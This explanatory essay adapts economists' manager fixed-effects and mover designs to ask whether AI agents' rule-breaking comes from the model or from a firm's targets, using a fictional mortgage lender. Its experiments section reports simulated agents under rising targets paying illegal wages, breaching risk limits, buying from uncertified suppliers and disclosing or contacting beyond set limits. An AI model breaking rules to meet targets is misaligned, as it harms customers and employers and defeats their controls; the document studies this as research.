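# Manager fixed-effects designs for separating AI model dispositions from firm incentives

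## The question and the method borrowed to answer it

A manager fixed-effects design is a statistical method for estimating how much of a company's conduct comes from the people who run it and how much from the company itself. Economists developed it by following executives from one employer to the next, as *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) did. A habit such as heavy borrowing probably belongs to the executive if it turns up wherever that executive goes, and to the company if it stays there after the executive leaves. AI models now work in many companies too, so the same reasoning could separate a model's own tendencies from the pressures each company puts on it. No published study appears to have carried out the whole design on AI systems in commercial use, though laboratory experiments bear on some of its parts.

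### A lender whose AI agents break its rules

Suppose a mortgage lender lets AI agents approve loans. An agent here is a program in which a language model takes actions itself, such as opening files and issuing approvals. The lender's rules cap a borrower's debt payments at 40% of income and require proof of that income. An audit finds that 8% of the loans the agents approved break at least one of these rules.

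This lender is fictional, but real lenders already use agents for much of the work around the decision. PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026) describes agents that review documents, score credit and assess risk autonomously. *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) describes a more limited agent at the bank TD that gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks also use AI to score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules.

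Two explanations fit the audit's findings. The model inside the agents may tend to cut corners, in which case it would approve bad loans at any lender. Or the task the lender set may cause the problem. The lender's instructions to the agents include a monthly lending target, staff bonuses depend on that target, and perhaps any worker, human or AI, would bend the rules to reach it.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the model cuts corners, the lender should replace it or press the developer to retrain it, and every other lender using that model has reason to check its own loans. If the targets are to blame, the lender needs to change them, because a new model will go on approving the same bad loans. Both may contribute, in which case the lender needs to know how much each contributes before it decides where to spend its money.

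### What counts as a disposition and what as an incentive

A disposition here means a tendency to act in certain ways that a model keeps from one deployment to another. AI researchers more often call this a "propensity", which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines as "systematic tendencies of a model to produce particular behaviours". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes what a system tends to do from what it can do, which is its capability.

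A disposition is a regularity in behaviour, not necessarily a goal. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of 23 models in 11 simulated settings, deliberately avoids the phrase "misaligned behaviour" for what it measured. The phrase suggests that a model acts as it does because its values differ from ours, and the study's observations often allow other explanations. In the study's example, a model that seldom interferes with its own shutdown may have little tendency towards self-preservation, or it may leave alone any process that humans have set up. These two kinds of model would behave alike in a shutdown test but differently elsewhere.

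At the lender, a model might approve bad loans because it interprets ambiguous payslips generously, or because it defers to whoever wrote the last message. Neither requires any wish to harm the lender, and both count as dispositions if they persist when other firms use the model. Bad arithmetic would persist too. Most people would call that a lack of capability, but researchers cannot distinguish it from a tendency to cut corners by comparing breach rates alone.

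Incentives are the targets, rewards, penalties and oversight that a firm sets for the people and AI systems working in it. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of AI agents making audit judgements, argues that such an agent has nothing to gain or lose, so pressure can influence it only as information. In practice, a target often reaches the agent as a sentence in its instructions. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee market, agents are told that the board has set a revenue target of $20,000 and that an agent that misses it will lose its role. The researchers added this instruction after seeing no misconduct from agents that simply maximised net income. It is an open question whether such instructions affect a model the way a bonus affects a loan officer, but the comparison between firms does not depend on the answer. The firm chose the target and can change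 it, so the target's influence counts as part of the firm's effect.

### Why one lender's record cannot settle the question

Eight breaches in 100 loans could come from a corner-cutting model at a lender with sensible targets or from an ordinary model at a lender with reckless targets. Auditing ten times as many loans would give a more precise breach rate but wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

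Economists face the same problem when they study wages. A firm with high average pay may pay everyone well, or it may employ people who would earn well anywhere. *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa, 2026) describes the extreme case of a firm that no worker joins or leaves during the study period. Its pay records cannot distinguish these explanations. Similarly, if a lender has only ever used one model, and no other lender uses that model, its records cannot separate the model's dispositions from the lender's incentives.

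The lender could read the agents' reasoning, which is often written down and can be candid. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, collected more than 6,000 violations by simulated purchasing agents and found that the agent's stated reasoning mentioned the rule in 96% of them. A note reading "approved to meet the monthly target" would be useful evidence that the target played a part, but the lender still wouldn't know whether another model, given the same target, would have refused the loan.

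### What experiments have found

In a laboratory, researchers can vary the model and the pressure separately. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, ran eight models through 30 periods of simulated business, with memory carried over between periods. The performance target either stayed fixed or rose every ten periods until no lawful action could meet it. One task was to manage a portfolio under a cap on risky holdings. Another was to set wages, with a final cost target of 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320.

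No model broke the rule in either task when the target was fixed. When the target rose, all eight broke the portfolio limit, but only five paid the illegal wage. GPT-5.4, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-5 kept to the minimum in every run. If every model breaks a rule, a lender would do best to change its targets, since choosing another of the eight would not have prevented the violation. If only some models break it, the lender could also choose one that complies.

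Okamoto and colleagues found a similar pattern in purchasing agents. They told twelve models to make large purchases only from certified suppliers, the cheapest of which charged $5,200, while an uncertified rival charged $2,800. Under identical conditions, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model, yet financial incentives and managers' demands produced large failures in all twelve. The effect of the same change also differed by model. When the researchers added a small, rarely enforced fine to a firmly worded rule, Gemini 3 Flash fell from full compliance to 34%, while GPT-OSS-120B's compliance did not change.

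Other researchers mostly emphasise the organisation. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Workerville*, gave six models the same tasks under 16 organisational set-ups, varying the supervisor's messages, the conduct of fellow agents and the contents of long-term memory. Unauthorised disclosure rose from 16.5% with no bad influence present to 60.1% with two, then fell to 50.3% with three. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a small Hong Kong asset manager whose agent sent updates to clients while a manager pressed for more recipients. The agent contacted people outside the firm's limits in 4 of 15 runs when its instructions included those limits, and in 13 of 15 when they didn't.

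Voroshilov concludes that deployment practice determines compliance, and that assurance about a model does not carry over to the setting where a firm uses it. The results support the second claim well, but the first is stronger than they justify, because the main comparison used a single model and so could not measure how much a different model would have mattered.

All of these are simulations, in which the researchers chose the pressures and could test every model under each one. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, found violation rates from 0.0% to 62.8% across twelve models under performance targets, but they caution that these rates do not estimate how often incidents happen in real deployments. Real firms choose their own models and set their own targets, so models and targets are not evenly paired.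 A study of real deployments has to work with the pairings that exist.

### Following models across firms, and firms across models

The borrowed idea is to watch the same model in many firms, and the same firm under several models. Take two fictional lenders over one year, with the number of rule-breaking loans per 100 approved:

| Lender | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|
| A | Model X: 8 | Model Y: 6 |
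| B | Model X: 3 | Model X: 3 |

In the first half of the year both lenders use model X, yet A has 5 more bad loans per 100 than B. The model can't explain that gap because both lenders use the same one. In July, A replaces X with Y and its rate falls by 2, while B keeps X and its rate doesn't change. On these figures, the lender matters more than the model. If both lenders had started at 8 bad loans per 100 and A had dropped to 1 after switching, model X would have been the more likely cause of the bad loans.

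The table is a very small example of panel data, which are repeated records of the same units over time. Unlike a single audit, which covers many lenders at one point in time, a panel shows what happened at each lender before and after a change. Here, each record also has to include the name of the model in use.

Lender A is what economists call a mover, a unit they observe in more than one pairing. In studies of executives, the movers are people who change firms, while here they are mostly firms that change models. Lender B never moves, but it is still useful because it shows what happened to a lender that kept its model.

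A statistician can estimate a fixed effect for every model and every lender from many such records. A fixed effect is a separate constant for each unit that captures whatever is stable about it, including things nobody measured. Lender A's constant therefore mixes its targets with everything else that stays the same there, such as its customers and its record-keeping. In Voroshilov's simulation, the state of the firm's contact list determined which rule the agent dropped, even though the model and the pressure were the same. The agent dropped the consent rule in all 15 runs when the records made it the easiest rule to drop, but kept it and relaxed another when the records were different. A large firm effect is therefore a reason to look at incentives first, but it doesn't prove that they are the cause.

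The main danger in any such comparison is confounding, which occurs when another factor influences the outcome and is also correlated with the thing under study. For example, if lenders with aggressive targets tend to buy the cheapest model, that model would have a bad record across the industry because of the targets. Following one lender through a change of model deals with this, since the lender's stable habits are present both before and after. It does not help if lender A softened its targets in the same month as it installed model Y, perhaps because a scandal prompted both. The drop from 8 to 6 would then be due partly or wholly to the softer targets. Mover studies have to assume that changes of pairing do not coincide with other shocks like this, an assumption that Bonhomme and colleagues call controversial even for wages, where economists have worked with it for decades.

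An effect is identified if unlimited records, together with the assumptions, would single out one answer. This is separate from precision. The effect is not identified for the lender with one model, and more loans would not change that. It is identified for the two lenders in the table, given the assumption about timing, though with so few loans the answer might still be imprecise. Even then, the data identify only differences between models. The table can show that X is worse than Y by 2 loans in 100, but not how far Y falls short of a model that never breaks a rule. A fault that every model shares to the same degree would not show up at all. The portfolio task that Ling and colleagues set comes close to this, since all eight models gave way there.

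### How models differ from executives

An executive usually runs one firm at a time, so a researcher who follows an executive from one company to the next is comparing different years, and perhaps a boom with a recession. A single AI model can serve thousands of firms at once, so the researcher can avoid this problem by comparing hundreds of firms in the same month. One model can also reach customers through several channels. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell the models of the AI developer Anthropic.

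The number of models, however, is small. Card, Heining and Kline's study of German wages, which Bonhomme and colleagues use as their running example, followed 16 million workers across 1.5 million workplaces. The drafters of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the rules for the most advanced models, according to a statement in *AI Act Documents*. Each provider may offer several models, and there are also less advanced ones, but the total is still tiny by the standards of labour economics. Adding ten thousand lenders to the panel would make the comparison between model X and model Y more precise, but the panel would still contain only two models.

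A developer can also change a model without notice. An executive who moves to a new firm is still the same person, but a product name may cover one set of model weights in March and another in April. The new version may behave differently. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors in the same product families and found that the rate of violations had risen in four families and fallen in five. Those versions were released openly, so a careful researcher could tell them apart. But if the developer of model X had quietly updated it in April, lender A's record would still list "model X" from January to June, and the 8 breaches in 100 would be an average over two different models.

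## How economists measured the style of executives, and what re-tests found

Bertrand and Schoar had difficulty finding enough executives who had moved between firms. They searched the Forbes lists of chief executives at the 800 largest American firms from 1969 to 1999, and the Execucomp database, which names the five best-paid executives at each of 1,500 listed firms from 1992 to 1999. They included only executives who had spent at least three years at each of two or more firms, long enough to influence each one. Slightly over 500 executives at about 600 firms met this condition. Of their moves, 117 were from one chief executive post to another, and 63% of those were to a different industry.

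They kept every year of data for these firms, including the years under executives who never moved. Those years help establish what is normal for each firm.

### The regression and the gain in fit

They then ran much the same regression for each company policy, such as the share of earnings that a firm pays out as dividends:

yᵢₜ = αₜ + γᵢ + βXᵢₜ + λ(CEO) + λ(CFO) + λ(other) + εᵢₜ

Here y is the policy at firm i in year t. The α terms are constants for each year, which absorb booms and recessions, and the γ terms are constants for each firm. X contains firm characteristics that change over time, such as size and cash flow. The λ terms are constants for individual executives, in three groups: chief executives, chief financial officers, and others such as heads of divisions. The error term is ε.

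An executive's λ is how far the policy departs from each firm's own norm while that executive is there, combined across the two firms. Someone who spent the whole period at one firm gets no λ, because their effect can't be separated from the firm's, as with the lender that has only one model. Bertrand and Schoar could have estimated a constant for people who spent part of the period at a single firm, but they chose not to because it would also pick up anything else that happened at the firm in those years.

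The economists judged whether executives mattered by how much adding them to the regression improved its fit. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in a policy that the regression accounts for. Adjusted R² subtracts a penalty for every constant, since even useless constants improve the fit a little. The table gives the results for eight of the policies and outcomes, with two further tests in the last two columns.

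| Policy or outcome | Adjusted R² without executives | Adjusted R² with executives | Carry-over to second firm | Carry-over with false arrival date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends as a share of earnings | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Cash holdings | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Research and development | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Number of acquisitions | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.49 | −0.02 |
| Leverage (borrowing) | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
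| Return on assets | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Selling and administrative costs | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Capital investment | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The gains in fit range from 2 points for leverage to 37 for selling and administrative costs. The evidence for leverage is weak, because constants for chief executives alone did not improve the fit. Some of the estimated differences between executives are large. At firms whose return on assets averages 16%, an executive at the 75th percentile is estimated to raise that return by about 3 percentage points, and one at the 25th percentile to lower it by about 3.

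### From the first firm to the second

A better fit does not prove that a habit moved with the executive. Bertrand and Schoar give the example of an executive who happens to be at a firm during a burst of acquisitions. The regression might assign that person a positive constant for acquisitions even if nothing similar happened at the next firm.

They therefore tested for carry-over directly. They ran the regression without the executive effects and calculated the residuals, the gaps between each firm's actual and predicted policy. They averaged these gaps over each executive's time at each firm, then regressed the second-firm average on the first-firm average. The coefficient for leverage was 0.40, so if an executive's first firm borrowed 10 points more than predicted, the second typically borrowed about 4 points more than predicted.

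The two measures differ more than Bertrand and Schoar's summary suggests. Selling and administrative costs had by far the largest gain in fit, but only 14% of an executive's deviation carried over to the next firm. For capital investment, the figure was 5%. Cash holdings gained only 3 points of fit, yet 74% of the deviation carried over. Some of the low figures may be due to noise in the first-firm averages, which pulls such coefficients towards zero. Still, a researcher who looked only at fit would have misidentified the policies that executives take with them.

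Carry-over has another possible explanation. Suppose that executives have no styles, but boards believe they do. A board that has already decided to buy other companies might recruit someone from a firm that has recently made many acquisitions. The hiring firm would then make many acquisitions too, but it would have done so without the new recruit.

Bertrand and Schoar used a placebo test to check whether boards had begun the new policies before hiring the executives. They pretended that each executive had joined the second firm three years early and left on the day of the real arrival. If boards had begun the policies before hiring, the carry-over from the executive's first firm should have appeared in those three years. The coefficients were close to zero, and all but two were statistically indistinguishable from it, so the changes in policy mostly came after the executive arrived. Bertrand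 and Schoar concede that a board might still have decided on a change by itself and waited for the new executive to arrive before starting it.

Bertrand and Schoar did not claim to estimate the causal effect of managers, because "there is no such thing as a random allocation of top executives to firms." They asked only whether policies change systematically with the people in charge. Such changes could occur because executives impose their habits on a firm, or because boards choose people whose habits suit a plan. To test the second explanation, Bertrand and Schoar dropped the changing firm characteristics, X, from the regression. If boards were matching executives to the firm's needs, the executives' constants should have grown, because they would now absorb needs that X had captured. The constants hardly changed. This is evidence against matching on needs visible in the accounts, but not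 against matching on a board's private plans, which X would not include.

### Why the F-test rejects too easily

Alongside the gains in fit, Bertrand and Schoar reported F-tests of whether all the executives' constants could be zero. These tests compare the differences between executives' spells at a firm with the year-to-year variation within each spell. If executives make no difference and each year is independent of the others, the ratio should be about 1. The ratio for chief executives was 16.7 for capital investment, and most of the other ratios were also too large to attribute to chance.

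However, a company's accounts are not independent from year to year, a pattern statisticians call serial correlation. A firm that borrows heavily to build a factory repays the debt over several years, so one year of high debt usually follows another. Its debt can easily stay above its norm throughout one executive's tenure and below it throughout the next, regardless of who the executives are.

This can distort the test badly. Suppose two executives run a firm in turn for five years each, and neither has any effect on its policy. Let the correlation between one year and the next be 0.8, between years two apart 0.8², and so on. Because nearby years resemble each other, the variance within a spell is only 0.34 times what it would be if the years were independent. The part of the ratio that measures the difference between the two spells is 1.8 times as large. Across many such firms, the ratio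 would be about 1.8 divided by 0.34, or just over 5. With hundreds of executives, the test would reject the hypothesis of no effect almost every time.

A serial correlation of 0.8 is realistic, since Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck*, measured that figure for investment in their data on chief executives. Bertrand and Schoar tried to allow for serial correlation by clustering, which treats the years of one firm as related observations. But clustering works well when many firms contribute to each estimate, and here an executive's constant usually depends on two firms.

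Berry and Fowler demonstrated the problem by simulating 20 organisations over 20 periods, with leaders who had no effect on outcomes. The F-test worked properly when the periods were independent, but it detected leader effects far too often when each period's outcome took even a fifth of its weight from the period before. Adjusted R² was also misleading. When they randomly shuffled the terms of real American mayors, so that the mayors' constants could not reflect anything the mayors had done, adjusted R² for growth in city employment was still 0.525. Part of that came from lasting differences between cities, but it was still 0.209 after they subtracted each city's average.

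Their solution was to use the shuffled data as the benchmark:

1. Regress the outcome on a constant for each leader and record R².
2. Shuffle the order of the leaders within each city, firm or team, keeping every term at its true length.
3. Run the regression again and record the new R².
4. Repeat many times, and count how often the shuffled data fit better than the real data.

Keeping each term in one block matters because a false mayor with eight consecutive years in office can pick up a slow rise in employment, just as a real one can. If the researcher scatters those years, the false mayor can't pick up the rise, so the benchmark is too low and the real leaders look important when they aren't.

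### Re-tests of the executive studies

Berry and Fowler found no sign that mayors affected employment. R² was 0.608 for the real mayors and averaged 0.606 in the shuffled data. They did find that national leaders affected economic growth, since only 3 of 1,000 shuffles explained growth better than the true order of leaders did. They also found clear effects for sports coaches, but little evidence that chief executives influenced company performance.

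The positive results for coaches and national leaders suggest that the method is sensitive enough to detect some effects. In simulations, it usually detected leaders who accounted for 15% of the variation in an outcome, but it could not reliably detect those who accounted for 5%. It also compares only the people who got the job. If boards hire equally capable chief executives, the test will find no differences between them, even though a randomly chosen person might ruin the firm.

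Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to replicate the original study and found that the executives' constants were generally smaller and less statistically significant. They then created false careers by randomly assigning executives to firms where they had never worked, and the results were generally as strong as those for the real careers. They conclude that the apparent power of executives to explain company policy may be largely a statistical artefact, but they leave open the possibility that executives have styles too complex to detect in financial statements.

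Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, tested whether a firm's policies change more than usual after an unplanned change of chief executive, as they should if executives differ in style. An earlier version of the study covered 8,615 firms from 1990 to 2007, according to the summary that Small (2011) posted on their behalf in *Managers Who Lack Style*. It used departures due to death, health problems and, in some of the analysis, ordinary retirement. Asset growth, investment, leverage and profitability changed no more than usual afterwards.

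When a chief executive left for other reasons, such as a dismissal, Fee and colleagues did find unusually large changes in policy. The changes were larger when the board probably had more candidates to choose from. They think boards that want a new direction look for someone who will take the firm there, and that a wider choice of candidates helps them find that person, so they do not conclude that executives are irrelevant. However, they conclude that executives do not carry their styles from one employer to another, and that the standard F-test is the wrong tool for finding styles.

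The null result after deaths is not decisive, because a board that suddenly loses its chief executive may choose the successor most likely to carry on as before. But the contrast between the two kinds of departure is hard to explain if executives simply bring their habits with them, and it fits better with boards that plan a change and recruit for it.

The carry-over coefficients are less vulnerable to the F-test problem than the rest of the original evidence, because a slow drift in borrowing at one firm cannot by itself move borrowing at another firm in the same direction. But matching could still explain them. A board that wants its firm to borrow less may well recruit from a firm that has just reduced its debt, and wait for the recruit to arrive before making the change.

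### Later evidence that managers matter

Researchers have continued to find manager effects with the original method. In *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020) followed 1,683 executives across 1,675 firms. Their outcome was market beta, which measures how strongly a firm's share price moves with the stock market. Adding executive fixed effects raised adjusted R² from 42.9% to 50.1%. They reported that they could not run the joint F-test with clustered errors because it involved too many constants. They instead used a correction that does not account for correlation between years.

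Schoar and colleagues also counted how many individual constants were statistically significant, to show that a few unusual people were not responsible for the result. At the 5% level, 703 of the 1,628 constants were significant, where chance alone should produce about 81. That benchmark is right only if the standard errors are right, and each constant again depends on two or three firms. A scramble like Jarosiewicz and Ross's would give a better benchmark. Schoar and colleagues also plotted beta around the time of each hire. It rose at once when firms hired executives with a beta-raising style and fell when they hired the opposite type. But the executives had been sorted into these types using estimates from the same firms and years, so some of this pattern was bound to appear.

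They acknowledge that firms may have hired executives to suit a level of risk already chosen. They also cite a 2020 study by Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, which found that chief executives' hospital stays affected investment and profitability. Boards don't choose when a chief executive falls ill, so this evidence avoids the matching problem. But the study measures the effect of a chief executive's absence, which is slightly different from the effect of style. A firm may suffer when its chief executive is away even if any other competent chief executive would have run it the same way.

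The evidence is stronger for managers further down the hierarchy. Metcalfe, Sollaci and Syverson, in *Managers and Productivity in Retail*, studied two large retail companies whose managers moved between stores. Company policy fixed most management practices, so differences that followed a manager from store to store probably came from the manager. The researchers found that managers accounted for a large share of the differences in productivity between stores, and that managers who did well in stable times also did well in turbulent ones.

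Metcalfe and colleagues also found that better managers tended to be in worse stores. Companies may match them this way deliberately, but the researchers argue that part of the pattern may come from a selection bias that could affect other studies of movers. For example, suppose all stores and all managers are equally good, and a company transfers a manager after a lucky year. Her results return to normal at the new store, so the regression rates the old store as the better of the two. Her successor at the old store also gets normal results, but because the regression rates that store highly, it gives the successor a low rating. The estimates then pair a good store with a bad manager, though neither is unusual. Such errors are worse when there are few moves per store, a problem known as limited mobility bias.

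The reverse could also happen when a lender drops a model after a bad quarter. The quarter was probably bad partly by chance, and the next model would get the credit when breaches returned to normal.

Random assignment removes this problem, and Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025) used it in a laboratory experiment, reported in *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* They recruited 555 people, mostly students, and tested each one's ability to solve numerical, spatial and analytical problems. Each team had one manager and two workers, and had to solve all three kinds of problem. Its lowest score among the three counted as the team's score, so the manager had to notice where the team was falling behind and move people accordingly. Each manager led four randomly formed teams.

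Weidmann and colleagues found that the same manager's teams kept doing better or worse than expected from the problem-solving ability of everyone in the team. A manager one standard deviation better than average raised a team's score by 0.22 standard deviations. The researchers tested the result against randomised data, so it does not depend on the standard F-test.

They also chose managers by lottery in half the sessions and gave the job to those who wanted it most in the other half. Teams whose managers were chosen for wanting the job did about 0.1 standard deviations worse than teams whose managers were chosen by lottery. Measured performance can therefore depend on how managers are selected, which is a reason to be careful with samples that include only people firms chose.

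A companion study of a South American grocery chain followed managers who moved between stores, though the moves were not randomly assigned. A manager one standard deviation better raised a store's annual sales by about $4.1 million, or roughly a quarter. Manager quality mattered 1.1 times as much as worker quality in the laboratory and 1.4 times as much in the stores. This rough agreement makes the store estimate more believable than it would be alone.

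These results concern skill at running a team or a store, not a taste for debt or acquisitions, so they do not restore confidence in the executive studies. They do suggest that the method is more likely to work when a manager acts directly on an outcome that firms measure often. A chief executive influences borrowing through a board and a finance department, and the effect appears in annual accounts. An AI agent that approves a loan more directly affects whether the loan breaks a rule, so in this respect it is more like a store manager. Dessein and Santos argue in *Managerial Style and Attention* that complex environments amplify small differences between managers, so the setting may matter too.

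### Checks for a study of AI models

A study of AI models should begin by testing its estimates against scrambled records. With data from several hundred lenders, researchers would keep the start and end dates of each lender's spell with a model but reassign the model names at random. No spell should receive the name of a model that its developer had not yet released. The researchers would then estimate the model effects on the scrambled records and repeat the procedure a thousand times to see how often those effects look as large as those from the real records.

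Swapping model names within one lender is not always enough. Lender A in the earlier example used model X for six months and model Y for six months, so swapping the names reverses the sign of the difference but leaves the fit unchanged. Berry and Fowler point out the same limitation for leaders who serve equal terms. The researcher can avoid it by shuffling names across lenders. If breaches really fall whenever a lender moves from X to Y, shuffling will reverse the order of the names at some lenders but not others, and a single constant for each model will fit the records less well than it does under the true names.

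The next check uses a false arrival date. For lender A, the researcher would discard the data from after the July switch and pretend that model Y had arrived in April. If breaches were already lower from April to June than from January to March, model Y cannot have caused that part of the fall. Because an agent may handle hundreds of loans a week, the false date can be weeks before the real one rather than three years. Like Bertrand and Schoar's placebo, this check would miss anything else that changed when the model arrived, such as softer targets in July.

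That gap is the reason to look for model changes that lenders did not choose, such as when a developer retires a model. Following Fee and colleagues, a researcher could compare these forced switches with voluntary ones. If breach rates change only after voluntary switches, the lenders' own plans are the more likely cause. But a forced switch can also be disruptive in itself. Berry and Fowler cite evidence that economic growth falls by 0.2 percentage points a year, on average, in the five years after a national leader dies unexpectedly. A random replacement should be as likely to be better as worse, so they take the fall as a sign that the transition itself does harm. Lenders might see more breaches after a forced switch because they had written their instructions for the old model. If lenders moved to different replacements, the researcher could compare them with one another, since all of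 them would have gone through the disruption.

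## Person or workplace: mover studies of misconduct and medical practice

The executive studies were mostly about investment and borrowing, but a lender whose agents break its rules has a problem with misconduct or bad habits. Other researchers have studied behaviour closer to this by following people from place to place, including tax avoidance, heart attack treatment and financial advisers' misconduct.

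The tax study is the most similar to the executive studies. Dyreng, Hanlon and Maydew (2010), in *The Effects of Executives on Corporate Tax Avoidance*, tracked 908 executives as they moved between firms and measured each firm's effective tax rate, the share of its profits that it pays in tax. They concluded that individual executives play a significant role in tax avoidance, beyond what firm characteristics can explain. According to the later *CEO age and tax planning*, Dyreng and colleagues followed Bertrand and Schoar's method and found that an executive's age explained little of the variation.

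The doubts about that method therefore apply here too. A firm can often set a large loss against later profits, which lowers its tax bill for years, whoever is in charge.

### How far movers adjust

Molitor (2016), in *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles*, measured how much American cardiologists change the way they treat heart attacks when they move. A cardiologist can order early cardiac catheterisation, threading a thin tube into the heart's arteries to find blockages, or can start with drugs and wait. On average, 43% of patients in a region had the procedure within two days, and regions at the 25th and 75th percentiles were 10 percentage points apart.

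Molitor used claims from 1998 to 2012 from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The claims covered 669,397 heart attacks and 19,945 cardiologists, of whom 3,089 moved between regions. Heart attacks suit this kind of study because patients go to a nearby hospital and usually see whichever cardiologist is on call, so doctors have little chance to choose their patients. A study of lenders would lose this advantage if lenders gave their AI agents only the simplest applications.

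The measure compares the change in a doctor's behaviour with the gap between the two places:

adjustment ratio = (mover's rate after − mover's rate before) ÷ (new place's rate − old place's rate)

Suppose a cardiologist moves from a region where 40% of patients have the procedure early to one where 50% do. The ratio is the change in her own rate divided by this 10-point difference. It is 0 if she practices as she did before, and 1 if her rate rises by the full 10 points, which would attribute the whole difference to the place. Molitor estimated a ratio of about 0.65, so the cardiologist's rate would typically rise by about 6.5 points. Molitor left each mover's own patients out of the regional rates, because including them would partly compare the doctor with herself.

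The ratio divides up only the gap between regions, not all the variation between doctors. A ratio of 0.65 means that place accounts for 65% of the gap, and differences in the kinds of doctors who work in each region account for the other 35%. For example, a cardiologist who moves between regions and performs the procedure 10 points more often than her colleagues in both has a ratio of 1, even though she has kept her own habit.

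For AI, the mover is usually the firm, so the ratio has the opposite meaning. A ratio of 0 means that the firm keeps its old breach rate, and 1 means that the model accounts for the whole gap. Suppose other lenders using model X average 7 rule-breaking loans per 100, and those using model Y average 3. Lender A switches from X to Y, and its rate falls from 8 to 6. The ratio is the 2-point fall divided by the 4-point gap, or 0.5. The model accounts for half of the gap between the two groups of lenders, and differences between the lenders that chose each model account for the rest. One lender's ratio would be very noisy, so a researcher would need to pool many switches.

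Molitor also checked whether aggressive doctors had chosen aggressive regions. Among cardiologists who started in the same region, those who later moved to more aggressive regions had treated patients no more aggressively than the others in the eight years before they left. Their rates jumped in the first year after the move and then stayed about level for the rest of the eight-year follow-up. If doctors had been slowly learning from new colleagues, their rates should have kept changing. Equipment shortages do not explain the jump either, since 89% of patients went to hospitals that could perform the procedure, and the estimate changed little when Molitor looked only at those hospitals.

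The size of the ratio depends on how the researcher defines the place and which patients count:

| Definition of the place | Comparison | Adjustment ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Movers who left the same region | 0.63 |
| Region | Each doctor before and after the move | 0.65 |
| Region | Each doctor before and after, using only patients who saw one cardiologist on the first day | 0.71 |
| Hospital | Each doctor before and after the move | 0.80 |

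Errors in measuring the gap usually pull the ratio towards 0, which makes the person look more important. For example, a cautious doctor who moves to an aggressive region may choose its most cautious hospital, so the change she experiences is smaller than the regional figures suggest. Molitor therefore also estimated how much of their old habits doctors keep. Compared with colleagues at the same hospital, movers kept 17% of the difference between their old region and new one. The same errors would also make this figure too low, so doctors keep at least 17%, and the adjustment ratio is at most 0.83. Molitor puts the true ratio between 0.66 and 0.83, so the place matters at least about twice as much as the doctor.

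Doctors who moved to more aggressive hospitals closed more of the gap than those who moved to less aggressive ones, and the ratios differed by 0.27. If lenders behave similarly, switching to a laxer model could change breach rates more than switching back, so researchers should estimate the two kinds of switch separately.

### Why the split varies

*Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care*, by Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams, followed Medicare patients over 65 instead of doctors, and used those who moved to separate the patient's influence from the place's. It found that 40–50% of the variation between regions in health care use is due to patients, through their health and preferences, and the rest is due to the place. The place's share is equivalent to a ratio of 0.5 to 0.6 on Molitor's scale. Bonhomme and colleagues add that the patient and place effects are positively correlated,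 so patients who would use a lot of care anywhere tend to live in places that provide a lot of it.

The two studies put doctors on opposite sides of the split between person and environment. Molitor treats the doctor as the person and everything else, including the hospital's equipment, procedures and other staff, as the environment. In the patient study, doctors are part of the place. Neither share is therefore a general measure of how much people matter compared with institutions.

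The split between person and workplace also depends on the behaviour. The two medical studies are weak evidence of this, because they differ in who moved as well as in what the researchers measured. Bertrand and Schoar's results are better evidence, since they used the same method for every policy and found that executives carried some habits to their next firm far more than other habits. A study of lenders should therefore estimate the split separately for each rule. Loans that exceed the debt cap might depend mostly on the lender's targets, while loans without proof of income might depend mostly on the model. A single breach rate would average the two and could mislead the lender about both.

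### Misconduct that spreads between co-workers

Misconduct among financial advisers tends to cluster in particular offices. Advisers may learn it from each other, dishonest advisers may choose to work together, or everyone in the office may face the same bad incentives. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2018) used mergers between American advisory firms to separate the first explanation from the other two. Its data for 1999 to 2011 include more than 26,000 substantiated cases of misconduct, mostly customer complaints of a kind the law treats as civil fraud.

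In their example, a firm whose Atlanta and Boston advisers have clean records merges with a rival that has branches in both cities. The rival's Atlanta advisers have a history of misconduct, but its Boston advisers don't. After the merger, the first firm's Atlanta advisers share an office with past offenders, while its Boston advisers have new colleagues with clean records. The two groups have the same employer before and after, so neither the firm's incentives nor its reasons for merging can explain a difference between them.

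Dimmock and colleagues found that after a merger, advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if their new co-workers had a history of it. They counted the co-workers' misconduct only before the merger and the adviser's only after it, so the adviser could not have influenced the co-workers' record. An earlier version of the study, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2015), covered 483 mergers and reported that 1.8% of advisers committed misconduct in the three years after a merger. A 37% increase would raise that risk to about 2.5%.

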